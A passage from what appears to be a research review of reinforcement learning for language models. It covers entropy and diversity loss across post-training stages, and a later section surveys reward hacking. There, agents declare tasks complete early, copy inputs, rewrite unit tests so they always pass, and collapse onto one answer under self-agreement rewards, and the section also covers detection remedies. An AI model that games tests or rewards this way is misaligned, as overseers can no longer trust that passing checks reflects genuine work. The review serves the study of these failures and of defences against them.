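In reinforcement learning, the order of tasks can matter a great deal. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and general chat in both orders, and compared the results with models trained on only one of the two. The mathematics training rewarded correct answers, and the chat training used a learned reward model.

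A model trained on mathematics and then on chat scored 9.6 points lower on chat than a model trained only on chat. With the order reversed, the gap on mathematics was only 1.3 points compared with a model trained only on mathematics. Cai and colleagues call this constraint on later learning *reasoning rigidity*.

The paper links the difference to policy entropy, which usually falls during mathematics training and rises during chat training. The model trained on mathematics first had lower entropy throughout its chat training than the chat-only model. Its responses may therefore have been too similar to each other for the reward model's scores to guide it toward a better style.

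The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment did not test whether raising the entropy would restore chat learning. Mathematics training could also have changed the network in other ways. The chat and mathematics benchmarks have different scales, so a 9.6-point gap on one isn't necessarily seven times as serious as a 1.3-point gap on the other.

Training on chat before mathematics made the second subject easier to learn, but it also caused more forgetting of the first. Mathematics training after chat sharply lowered the model's chat scores, while chat training after mathematics did less damage to its mathematics performance.

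There is no sign that reward saturation caused any of this. The models made only two passes through each dataset, and entropy can fall without a model mastering the task. But a long run on problems with checkable answers would probably lower entropy in the same way and leave the model in a similar state at the start of its next task.

### Too much supervised training before reinforcement learning

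Language models usually learn from worked solutions before reinforcement learning begins. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, tested whether this supervised stage can go on too long. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems, saved it at five points, and gave each version the same GRPO training. The scores below are averages over three runs:

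| Passes through the supervised data | Pass@1 before GRPO | Pass@10 before GRPO | Highest pass@10 during GRPO | Pass@10 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1% | 66.3% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 16.3% | 66.0% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 15.9% | 65.5% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 17.3% | 67.5% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 70.0% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

The version with the highest accuracy before GRPO went on to reach by far the lowest peak.

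The gap between the first and last rows is smaller in the last column, at 4.4 points. That column reports a fuller evaluation, with 128 attempts per problem instead of 20. In this evaluation, every version also scored lower after GRPO than before it. A late decline doesn't obviously explain the lower final scores, because in one run the least-trained version stayed within 5% of its peak to the end.

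Aphale and Liu blame a loss of variety. Supervised training lowered policy entropy from 0.227 to 0.120, and they argue that the attempts in each group became so similar that they all failed together. In one run, pass@1 for the most heavily trained version fell to 2% during GRPO. At that success rate, about 85% of groups of eight contain no successes and therefore provide no learning signal.

This explains why the model had trouble recovering, but not why it got worse. If all the problems were equally hard, about four in five groups would contain both successes and failures at the original success rate of 18.7%. So the model probably had a usable signal at the start, and something about how it responded to that signal made it worse.

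Entropy also doesn't explain some of the comparisons. In one run, the version with 3.8 passes had higher entropy than the version with 1.9 but reached a much lower peak. The larger DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B ended its supervised training with an entropy of 0.185, lower than that of the least-trained Qwen version, and still did well under GRPO. Its pass@1 was at least 35% from the start, so the answers in a group seldom all failed.

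*When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same general problem but attributes it to lost plasticity. Heavily trained models were overconfident and had sharper loss landscapes, in which a small change to the weights has a large effect on the loss. Blending the model with its original version and resetting selected neurons improved later reinforcement learning on mathematics and agent tasks. But blending may also make the model's answers more varied, so the improvement could come from restored plasticity or from the added variety.

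### A rigid network or a narrow policy

Two problems could produce these failures. The network's weights may no longer respond well to any training signal. Or the network may still be able to learn, but its policy is so narrow that it never produces anything new for the trainer to reinforce.

Suppose the best approach to a new task has a probability of 0.1% under the current policy. In the simple softmax model used earlier, supervised training on a solution that uses this approach raises its logit at a rate of 0.999. If the network learns from its own attempts instead, the expected rate is the approach's probability times its advantage, which is at most 0.001. The same healthy network therefore learns about a thousand times more slowly from its own attempts than from supervised solutions.

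This suggests a test. Take a heavily trained model and a less trained copy, and teach both the same new task in two ways, once from supplied solutions and once by reinforcement learning from their own attempts. The two explanations predict different results for the heavily trained model:

| Problem | Learning from supplied solutions | Learning from its own attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid network | Slow | Slow |
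| Narrow policy | Normal | Slow |

The new task should be unrelated to anything either copy has learned, because otherwise forgetting could be mistaken for rigidity. Both copies should start with a fresh optimizer, as Schulz's did, so that leftover momentum doesn't affect the comparison.

Each of the language-model experiments above covers only part of this test. Hernandez-Garcia et al. and Ren et al. measured learning from supplied text, while Cai et al. and Aphale and Liu measured learning from a model's own attempts. Schulz used both kinds of training, but in separate experiments with different model copies.

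A test of easy reward in particular should use a less trained copy from when reward first saturates and a more trained copy from thousands of steps later in the same run. The run on the single sail problem would be a good source because training continued long after reward saturated. Repeating the run without the entropy bonus would show whether any damage came from the long stretch of high reward or from the other terms that kept changing the weights.

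## Comparisons of released models: diversity before and after post-training

Some developers release several checkpoints of the same language model. The first is the *base model*, trained only to predict text. The others come from later stages of *post-training*, the further training that turns it into a useful assistant. Researchers can give every checkpoint the same prompts, sample many answers and measure how much each checkpoint's answers differ from one another. This tests models that people use, but each stage of post-training changes many things at once.

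### Wording, meaning and logic

Suppose a model answers the question "Should our town close Main Street to cars?" three times:

1. "Yes, closing it would bring in more shoppers."
2. "Yes, without traffic the stores would get extra customers."
3. "No, closing it would bring in fewer shoppers."

The first two answers share only two words but make the same point. The first and third share six of their eight words but contradict each other. How diverse these answers are therefore depends on whether one measures wording or meaning.

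A wording score counts the distinct words and phrases in a set of answers. A meaning score first converts each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A logic score uses a classifier that estimates whether one answer implies or contradicts another. Averaging over all pairs of answers gives

$$D_{\text{meaning}} = 1 - \overline{\cos(e_i, e_j)}, \qquad D_{\text{logic}} = 1 - \overline{P(\text{implies}) - P(\text{contradicts})}$$

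where e is an embedding and the cosine is 1 for two identical ones. The logic score is 0 if all the answers imply one another, about 1 if they are unrelated, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh agreement. Embeddings largely reflect the topic, so the meaning score would probably rate the first and third answers as similar, while the logic score would separate them.

The Vendi score converts the same embeddings into an effective number of different answers. If 16 answers consist of two unrelated sentences repeated eight times each, the score is 2.

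### How RLHF got the blame

Conjecture's online post *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) took the term "mode collapse" from research on an earlier type of image generator. It compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version trained to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 kept replying that there is no one answer to this question. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly.

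The sameness was hard to remove. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely, produced gibberish before it produced useful variety. When the author changed a sentence partway through an answer, the model often returned to almost the same ending.

The post originally attributed all this to RLHF, but was later corrected because OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI had instead used supervised training on human-written examples and on model outputs that raters had given the highest rating.

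A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The preference for 97 was gone, and no model consistently had the highest entropy across four prompts. One commenter objected that entropy over the next word can miss mode collapse, because a model could tell stories with very different plots that all end at a wedding party. The same commenter found text-davinci-003 much more repetitive than text-davinci-002 at writing poems. The post's author had already tried comparing embeddings, but gave up because similar answers had embeddings that were far apart.

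### Supervised training compared with RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made a more controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to imitate human summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it with PPO against a reward model learned from about 64,000 human comparisons. From each version, they sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts.

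After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than after supervised training alone. The logic score showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. The reward model's preferences alone don't explain this, because when Kirk and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model, the chosen summaries varied across posts in wording and meaning at least as much as that model's ordinary summaries.

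A stronger KL penalty made summaries of the same post less varied, even though it should hold the policy closer to the supervised model, which was more varied. The formula for the best policy under a penalty is evidently a poor predictor of the policies these runs produced.

Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in initial tests on models trained to follow general instructions. They suspect that their measures suit short texts better, and the RLHF models' longer answers made the comparison harder. Their main comparison starts after supervised training, so it can't show how much variety that stage had already removed.

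### Three lines of training from one base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the losses from the base model onward. They used 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers publish both the training data and the checkpoints from each stage. The checkpoints belong to three lines of training:

- **Think** learned from about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. RLVR came last.
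- **Instruct** started from Think's supervised checkpoint and trained on another 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without the reasoning. It then went through its own DPO and RLVR stages.
- **RL-Zero** consists of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with different kinds of rewards.

The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summarization and fiction. They removed the reasoning and compared only the final answers. The table shows the average change in the meaning score at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score:

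| Line | Supervised training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct ended up about equally narrow. Think lost nearly all of its variety during supervised training. Instruct's broader examples restored some of that variety, but DPO then removed much of what they had restored.

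Reinforcement learning reduced diversity little on average, but the RL-Zero result is weak evidence of this because those models barely changed from the base model and would be expected to keep most of its variety. They answered 50% to 61% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K correctly on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's answers were alike only because the model reasoned first. They made the model skip its reasoning and reported that variety did not recover on any task, but their detailed results contradict this for summaries. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the final Think model's meaning score rose from 0.09 to 0.22 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.28. Those summaries were much worse, so some of the extra variety may have come from errors. On mathematics, skipping the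 reasoning lowered accuracy and left the meaning score almost unchanged.

### Fewer ideas, but not fewer words

Averaged over all tasks, the meaning score fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The effective number of different answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The wording score usually stayed level or rose. In fiction, Think's wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its meaning score fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the final model told more similar stories in more varied language.

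Part of the rise in the wording score may come from less repetition within each answer. The score pools the phrases from all 16 answers, so a base model that repeats itself within a single answer also scores low. If post-training mostly removed this repetition, the score would rise even if the answers were no more different from one another.

On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics, the logic score fell from 1.09 in the base model to 1.04 in Think and 0.95 in Instruct. Think's answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, but Instruct's did not. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether Think's contradictions reflected different points of view or incoherence.

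A model can also lose variety by making fewer mistakes. To isolate this effect, the researchers measured variety again among correct answers only. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83% of the drop remained. In mathematics, 57% to 64% remained, compared with 38% on the programming benchmark MBPP and less than 10% on another, HumanEval. Fewer errors therefore explain most of the loss in programming but little of it on IFEval.

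### Easy tasks and easy reward

Karouzos and colleagues report that diversity falls the most on easier tasks with one dominant solution. After supervised training, Think kept 36% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, where it was 92% accurate, but 54% on harder geometry problems, where it was 50% accurate.

This pattern does not hold across all the tasks. By the same measure, Think kept only 20% on one summarization task and 25% on PRISM, neither of which has a single dominant solution. Even if diversity collapsed most on easy tasks, easy reward could not be the direct cause here, because supervised training uses no reward.

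The most suggestive result for reward saturation is from Instruct's final stage, where reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K, far more than on any other task in either the Think or Instruct line. The finished Instruct model was 80% accurate on GSM8K, so it probably succeeded on many similar training problems most of the time. However, some of the lost variety would have been wrong answers. The study doesn't record how often the model earned full reward during training, so the drop could have happened before the reward saturated, after it, or both.

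Nearly all comparisons of released models have the same gap. They show that post-trained models give more uniform answers, but we can't tell from a checkpoint saved at the end of a stage how much of that stage the model spent on problems it had already mastered. Longer training alone did not clearly reduce diversity further. Two of the RL-Zero models, for mathematics and code, have later versions that trained for more steps, and on the eight tasks outside mathematics, reasoning and code, the later versions' answers were about as varied as the earlier ones' or more so.

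### Different models, similar answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked whether switching models gives a user more variety. They collected 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. In 79% of the model and request combinations they analyzed, the average similarity among one model's answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. For example, two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

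Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1. But two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a format. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in the original study, so some of the convergence is real.

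They also examined the original paper's best-known example, in which metaphors about time appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Among 2,150 of the original answers, 90% used a river and 3% used weaving. The answers were therefore more concentrated on one idea than the two-cluster description suggests, with many rare alternatives. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the clusters more cautiously and says that unrelated requests are not a matched baseline.

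Neither study measured how often people choose a river. The metaphor is ancient, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Since *Artificial Hivemind* did not compare models before and after post-training, it can't show which stage made them alike.

### Objectives, examples and raters

One explanation for the narrowing is that reward training tends to favor whichever good answer is already more common, as in the earlier example with prime numbers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes it to the KL penalty itself, which it says gives too much weight to majority opinions. These explanations fit the loss of diversity that Kirk and colleagues measured after RLHF, but they can't directly explain the narrowing in text-davinci-002 or in the supervised stage of Think.

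Narrow training examples explain those cases better. A model trained to imitate two other models will pick up their habits. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a clear case in which Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's recurring stories about a character named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

Supervised training doesn't always narrow a model, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can also be more varied than the text they should match, and that supervised training can correct errors in either direction. The comparison between Think and Instruct isn't a clean test of the data, because Instruct inherited Think's weights and its examples differed in format and subject as well as in the number of sources. DeepSeek-R1, one of Think's two teachers, was itself trained with reinforcement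 learning, so some of the narrowness in the supervised examples may have come from that training.

Human raters may also prefer familiar text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this *typicality bias* and argue that it is a basic cause of mode collapse that lies in the preference data rather than the algorithm. Raters tend to favor answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even among answers matched for correctness.

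The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how a small bias could grow. Suppose the reward for an answer y includes a familiarity bonus of α ln π_ref(y). For two equally good answers, the best policy then has odds of

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\right)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$$

If the reference model compares time to a river four times as often as to a thief, and β = 0.04, a bonus with α = 0.04 raises the odds of the river comparison from 4:1 to 16:1. A bonus with α = 0.1 raises them to 128:1.

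Replacing human raters with a language model might not remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes evidence that model judges prefer text that is easy for them to predict, whoever wrote it. In its own experiments, post-training made a model's writing more predictable but barely changed the model's preference for predictable writing when it acted as a judge.

Typicality bias can't act directly when a program checks the answer, so it doesn't explain the narrowing in RLVR runs. All three causes probably contribute, in proportions that depend on the model. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study by Liu in which supervised training preserved variety and DPO reduced it. The reverse happened in the Think line.

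### When a narrow answer is a good one

Some narrowing of a model's answers is an improvement. If a claim is 80% likely to be true, a useful assistant should answer "probably" every time, instead of "yes" four times out of five and "no" the fifth. When someone asks how many divisors 360 has, the assistant should always answer 24.

Even in fiction, quality improved as diversity fell. In the Olmo comparison, a language-model judge preferred stories by Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the effective number of different stories had fallen from 6.9 to about 2.6. But the judge compared only one story with another, so its preferences could not reflect how similar each story was to the same model's next 15.

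Variety can also help on problems with one right answer. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample several answers and take the most frequent one. On algebra problems, one of the RL-Zero models and the Think model without its reasoning were both about 49% accurate. Taking the most frequent of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied as the Think model's.

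A narrow default does less harm if users can still ask for something else. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the request for a metaphor, for example by telling the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. Rewording did not significantly increase the number of different ideas.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training can remove that option too. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one that favors individual choice and one that favors the group. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer one side, using supervised training, DPO or RLHF. The training signal in this controlled experiment was deliberately one-sided, so the results don't show how far ordinary post-training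 goes in this direction.

With supervised training, the models soon chose the favored side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they became worse at choosing the other side when explicitly told to, even on subjects absent from the training data. Both effects also appeared with DPO and RLHF, and a weaker KL penalty made the second one worse. The supervised models therefore kept losing flexibility after they had almost fully learned the preference, which resembles training past mastery, though those runs had no reward to saturate.

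Most of the failures were not refusals. Dierking and colleagues showed the models a description of one side and asked which of the two answers matched it. When a model failed to follow the instruction on a question, it usually failed this test too. Training only on such matching questions restored much of the lost flexibility, and the models mostly kept their preferred side as the default.

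## Testbeds and case reports: agents that find a shortcut to reward

An agent that finds a shortcut can earn full reward on every attempt without learning its task. The update formulas depend only on the rewards, so the reward stops changing the model, just as it would if the agent had mastered the task.

### A brake and a trap

Once the shortcut always works, reward no longer pushes the policy further toward it or back toward the intended task. This saturation may limit how strongly the policy learns the shortcut, but it may also leave the policy stuck with it.

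Both readings follow from the factor p(1 − p), but they describe the end state better than how the policy gets there. Suppose a shortcut always earns a reward of 1, while the intended strategy works 30% of the time, and a GRPO group of 16 rollouts contains 15 shortcuts and one genuine attempt. If the genuine attempt succeeds, all 16 rewards tie and nothing changes. If it fails, it gets an advantage of −3.87 and each shortcut gets +0.26. Such a group can therefore make the intended strategy less likely, but never more likely. The brake takes full effect only when the policy has almost stopped trying the intended strategy, which is also when the trap is hardest to escape.

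It also matters whether the model masters the task before it finds the shortcut. If it does, the shortcut earns the same reward as fifteen genuine successes, and training doesn't reinforce it. Mastery therefore gives some protection against shortcuts that earn no more reward than the real solution, but none against a shortcut that earns more, as in Turner and Einhorn's wireheading example.

### Closing the loophole later

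Suppose the trainer notices the shortcut and fixes the grader, so that only the intended strategy earns reward. What happens next depends on how often the policy still uses that strategy. If it always works when tried, the numbers for groups of 16 are:

| Rollouts that use the intended strategy | Groups containing at least one | Expected number in a batch of 64 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 1 |
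| 1 in 100 | 15% | 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 52 |

At 1 in 1,000, nearly every group consists of 16 failed shortcuts with tied rewards, so GRPO doesn't discourage the shortcut that has just stopped working. A trainer that gives −1 for every failure and subtracts no baseline would at least push the policy away from the shortcut.

Recovery is still possible, since a batch of 64 groups contains about one useful group on average, but it is slow. In the one-number model used earlier, the plain policy gradient takes about 76 times as long to reach a 50% success rate when it starts from 1 in 1,000 as when it starts from 1 in 10. A KL penalty could help if the reference model used the intended strategy more often, and so could going back to an earlier checkpoint.

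### Stopping early and copying the input

*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes an agent that learned to stop early. The agent, built on a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, had to navigate between screens in a simulated phone interface, where it could click an icon or declare the task complete. Early in one run, its reward rose quickly while its outputs became much shorter, because it was declaring the task complete instead of navigating.

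The main text describes a reward of 1 for reaching the target screen and 0 otherwise, so an agent that stopped elsewhere would get no reward. But the appendix attributes the loophole to a reward based mainly on the agent's final output, and the agent normally ends a successful attempt by declaring the task complete. The run therefore probably used a less strict check than the one in the main text.

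The researchers fixed the problem by training mostly on clicks. Reward then rose gradually and output length stayed stable. Removing the shortcut allowed the agent to learn, but the comparison is between two separately trained models, so it doesn't show whether the agent that had learned to stop early could have recovered.

Another result from the same project shows that a saturated reward can still maintain the behavior it rewards. In a version that trained on single steps, the agent earned separate points for choosing the right type of action and for using the right format. These scores soon averaged 0.98 and 0.95, and the researchers describe them as working like constraints from then on. The agent learned little new from them, but an attempt that broke the format would still have lost points. A working shortcut is maintained in the same way, because any attempt that abandons it and fails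 will score below the rest of its group.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to rewrite search queries, with a reward between 0 and 1 for how well the top ten results ranked the relevant documents. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the original queries already scored 0.663. Sensible rewrites often scored lower, so models in this kind of training tended to settle on copying the query they were given, a shortcut that didn't earn full reward.

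Sixteen copies of one query all earn the same score, so they provide no learning signal for GRPO, and the policy can get stuck well below the maximum reward.

The researchers tried two remedies, a prompt that encouraged rewriting and a small penalty for copying:

| Training setup | Retrieval score | Queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows leaving the query unchanged | 0.671 | 50.9% |
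| Prompt that encourages rewriting | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| Encouraging prompt and a penalty for copying | 0.692 | 99.8% |

The prompt accounted for nearly all of the effect. This makes sense, because a penalty that applies equally to 16 copies leaves them tied. The penalty can change the policy only if some rollouts already contain a rewrite, and the prompt produces those. The slightly lower score with the penalty suggests that copying is sometimes the right answer. Even with the permissive prompt, the model changed about half the queries, so this run had not collapsed completely.

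### Why the shortcut comes back

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) followed a shortcut from its first appearance. They trained two small chat models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems of medium and high difficulty. A program that ran earned a reward of 0.5, and passing every test earned another 3. Wu and Tang gave the models permission to overwrite the tests but never suggested it.

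Training went through three phases, which recurred with five random seeds for each model:

1. For about ten steps, many rollouts rewrote the tests. Most of these attempts failed, because the new tests still made real checks that the model's own program couldn't pass.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly went back to solving the problems, with little success.
3. After about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time with versions that could not fail. This strategy dominated the rest of the run.

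Wu and Tang argue that the rebound happens because reward for genuine solutions is scarce. When they switched to easy and medium problems, Phi kept solving them and never returned to the shortcut, but the weaker Llama did return to it. They then capped the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10 out of 256 rollouts. The lower the cap, the sooner both models went back to rewriting the tests. This is good evidence for their explanation, because the cap changes how much training reinforces genuine solutions without changing the problems.

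The rewards give a model a strong incentive to rewrite the tests. If its programs always run and 15% of them pass, a genuine attempt earns 0.95 on average, while a successful rewrite of the tests earns 3.5. At a 90% pass rate, a genuine attempt would still average only 3.2. Easier problems therefore weaken the incentive without removing it, and Phi might still have found the shortcut in a run longer than 200 steps.

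They also suggest that solving problems in the second phase taught the models what a passing program looks like, and that this improved the later shortcut. They didn't test this, and the models may have found a working version by chance.

By the end, Phi rewrote the tests in 99.9% of its attempts. When the researchers took away the permission to do so, it solved 1.2% of new problems from the same source, compared with 15.2% for a copy that never had the permission. On HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, it solved 57.3%, compared with 68.2% for the copy. Phi could evidently still program, so much of the drop on problems from the original source may have come from a habit of rewriting the tests, which no longer worked.

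### Penalizing the shortcut from inside the model

Wu and Tang's remedy uses the network's internal activity to detect the shortcut. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the speaker takes an illegitimate shortcut, and averaged the differences in the model's activations. The result is a direction that they could use to score each rollout. If z is how far a rollout's score lies above its group's average, in standard deviations, its reward r becomes

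$$r' = r\,\bigl(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\bigr) \quad \text{for } z>0$$

where σ is the logistic function and α sets the strength. Rollouts at or below the average keep their reward. The paper calls this a discount, but with its setting of α = 2 it is a penalty, because σ(z) is above one half whenever z is positive. A successful shortcut one standard deviation above average would go from 3.5 to about −1.6.

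| Training with permission to overwrite tests | Phi: tests rewritten | Phi: problems solved | Llama: tests rewritten | Llama: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Suppressing the direction while generating | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a separate judge model | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Penalty from the model's own activations | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

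The method can also restore variation to a saturated group. If all 16 rollouts use the shortcut, they normally tie, but the penalty separates those with higher scores from those with lower ones. This teaches the policy to use lower-scoring versions of the shortcut, but it doesn't produce a genuine solution. The experiments applied the penalty from the start of training, so they test whether it can prevent the policy from learning the shortcut, not whether it can correct a policy that already uses it.

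A quarter of Phi's attempts still rewrote the tests. Models trained without permission to overwrite the tests did so only about 2% of the time when later given the chance. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting permissions is generally simpler. Their method would matter more for loopholes nobody knows about.

Model size and the choice of algorithm may also affect how far exploitation goes. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose between answering and refusing questions about images. Their simplest reward favored refusals. As the 2-billion-parameter model's reward rose, a much larger judge model rated its answers progressively lower and classified 42.6% of them as reward hacking. At 32 billion parameters, only 18.3% were classified that way, but the judge still rated the model's earlier answer higher in 54.9% of comparisons.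 When the reward gave credit for matching a reference answer, quality improved on average at every size.

In a more extreme test, one exact refusal phrase earned +5 and everything else earned −1. The judge found less hacking with GRPO (48% to 53%) than with RLOO (67% to 68%), a similar algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO for unreliable rewards. But GRPO was the slowest to reach high reward, so it might have shown as much hacking in a longer run.

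### When agreement is the reward

The most direct shortcut arises when a model's own answers determine its reward. In *majority-vote training*, the trainer rewards every rollout that agrees with the most common answer in its group, so the correct answer doesn't need to be known. But a policy that gives the same answer to every question also always earns full reward, as in the earlier run where the model answered 0 to unrelated science questions.

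Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with 32 rollouts for each problem. At first, accuracy on held-out competition problems rose about as fast as in training with the true answers. On the 17,000 problems of the DAPO dataset, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final level reached with true answers, and then collapsed. When it collapsed, the majority-vote reward and the model's distance from its starting point both jumped. The model then wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

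The same paper contains the clearest example of saturation stopping a model before it finds a shortcut. When the researchers trained on only the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the model soon settled on a single answer to nearly every problem, but the answers differed between problems and accuracy stayed high. They suggest that the model agreed with itself on all 30 problems, which ended the updates, before it found that it could give every problem the same answer. On a large dataset, new problems keep producing disagreement, so the reward keeps pushing the model toward consistency until it finds the easiest way to achieve it. When saturation ends the updates, the model keeps its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

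He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why the model settles on one answer to each problem. They apply the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the current policy as the reference. Each round of full training then multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), and repeating this drives its probability to 1, a result similar to one proved in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025). However, the theorem assumes that the majority answer to each problem never changes. That fits the 30-problem run, where the model kept a separate answer for each problem. It doesn't describe the collapse on the large dataset, where the model must have abandoned most of its original majority answers to give the same answer to every problem.

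He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with five rewards based on agreement or confidence. All five improved the model at first and later harmed it, and nearly every setting they tried affected only the timing. The most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. How the model collapsed depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made answers too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict.

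A collapsed policy may be less damaged than it looks. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that after a collapse under majority voting, scores on programming and general knowledge were about the same as before. The model's reasoning stayed mostly orderly, but it put a consistent wrong answer in the box at the end. Shafayat and colleagues saw random text instead, so the severity of collapse seems to vary between runs. Collapse under the confidence-based rewards did lower scores on other tasks.

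### Preventing the collapse and undoing it

The most direct remedy is to stop the model from changing the answers it is graded against. Shafayat and colleagues took the majority answers from the original model once and kept them fixed. This made training much more stable, and the model performed about as well as it did with updated votes. Giving the same answer to every problem no longer earns reward, because the majority answers were fixed before the model learned to do this. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse, at least through three passes.

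*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the votes change but masks the tokens of the final answer, so the model trains only on the reasoning before it. In ordinary majority-vote runs, the number of different answers per batch fell as accuracy collapsed. The paper's method avoided this on three models. With Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 43.3% over nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for the best checkpoint of majority voting and 43.9% for training with true answers. The gain doesn't come from masking alone, because the method also gives partial credit to less common answers and adds comparisons between pairs of solutions. Giving the same answer to every question would still earn the most reward, and the model could in principle learn reasoning that leads to that answer.

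Exploration can also prevent collapse, and here the theory makes the trap precise. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, studied a single problem with n possible answers. The reward for an answer is the chance that another sample agrees with it, and an exploration term of strength c pulls the policy toward giving every answer equally often. They proved that:

- if c is below 1/n, only policies that favor one answer are stable;
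- if c is above n/(4(n − 1)), every policy ends up spread evenly;
- between these values, the result depends on the starting point.

With ten answers, the limits are 0.10 and 0.28, so undoing a collapse takes almost three times the strength needed to prevent one when the policy starts even. A strength of 0.15 would keep an even policy even, but it could not restore a policy that already gives one answer more than half the time. A model that starts out giving one answer 20% of the time already needs 0.18 to prevent collapse.

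They tested a related bonus for rare answers on MATH-500 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It prevented the collapse, kept more correct answers among the samples and raised pass@32, but it lowered pass@1. An exploration term that treats all answers alike preserves their order, so it can keep a correct minority answer available without making it the majority. Other methods are designed to detect when that answer begins to disappear. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one, TTRL-Guard, and notes that the method's reward still depends on the model's own answers.

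### What else the model learns

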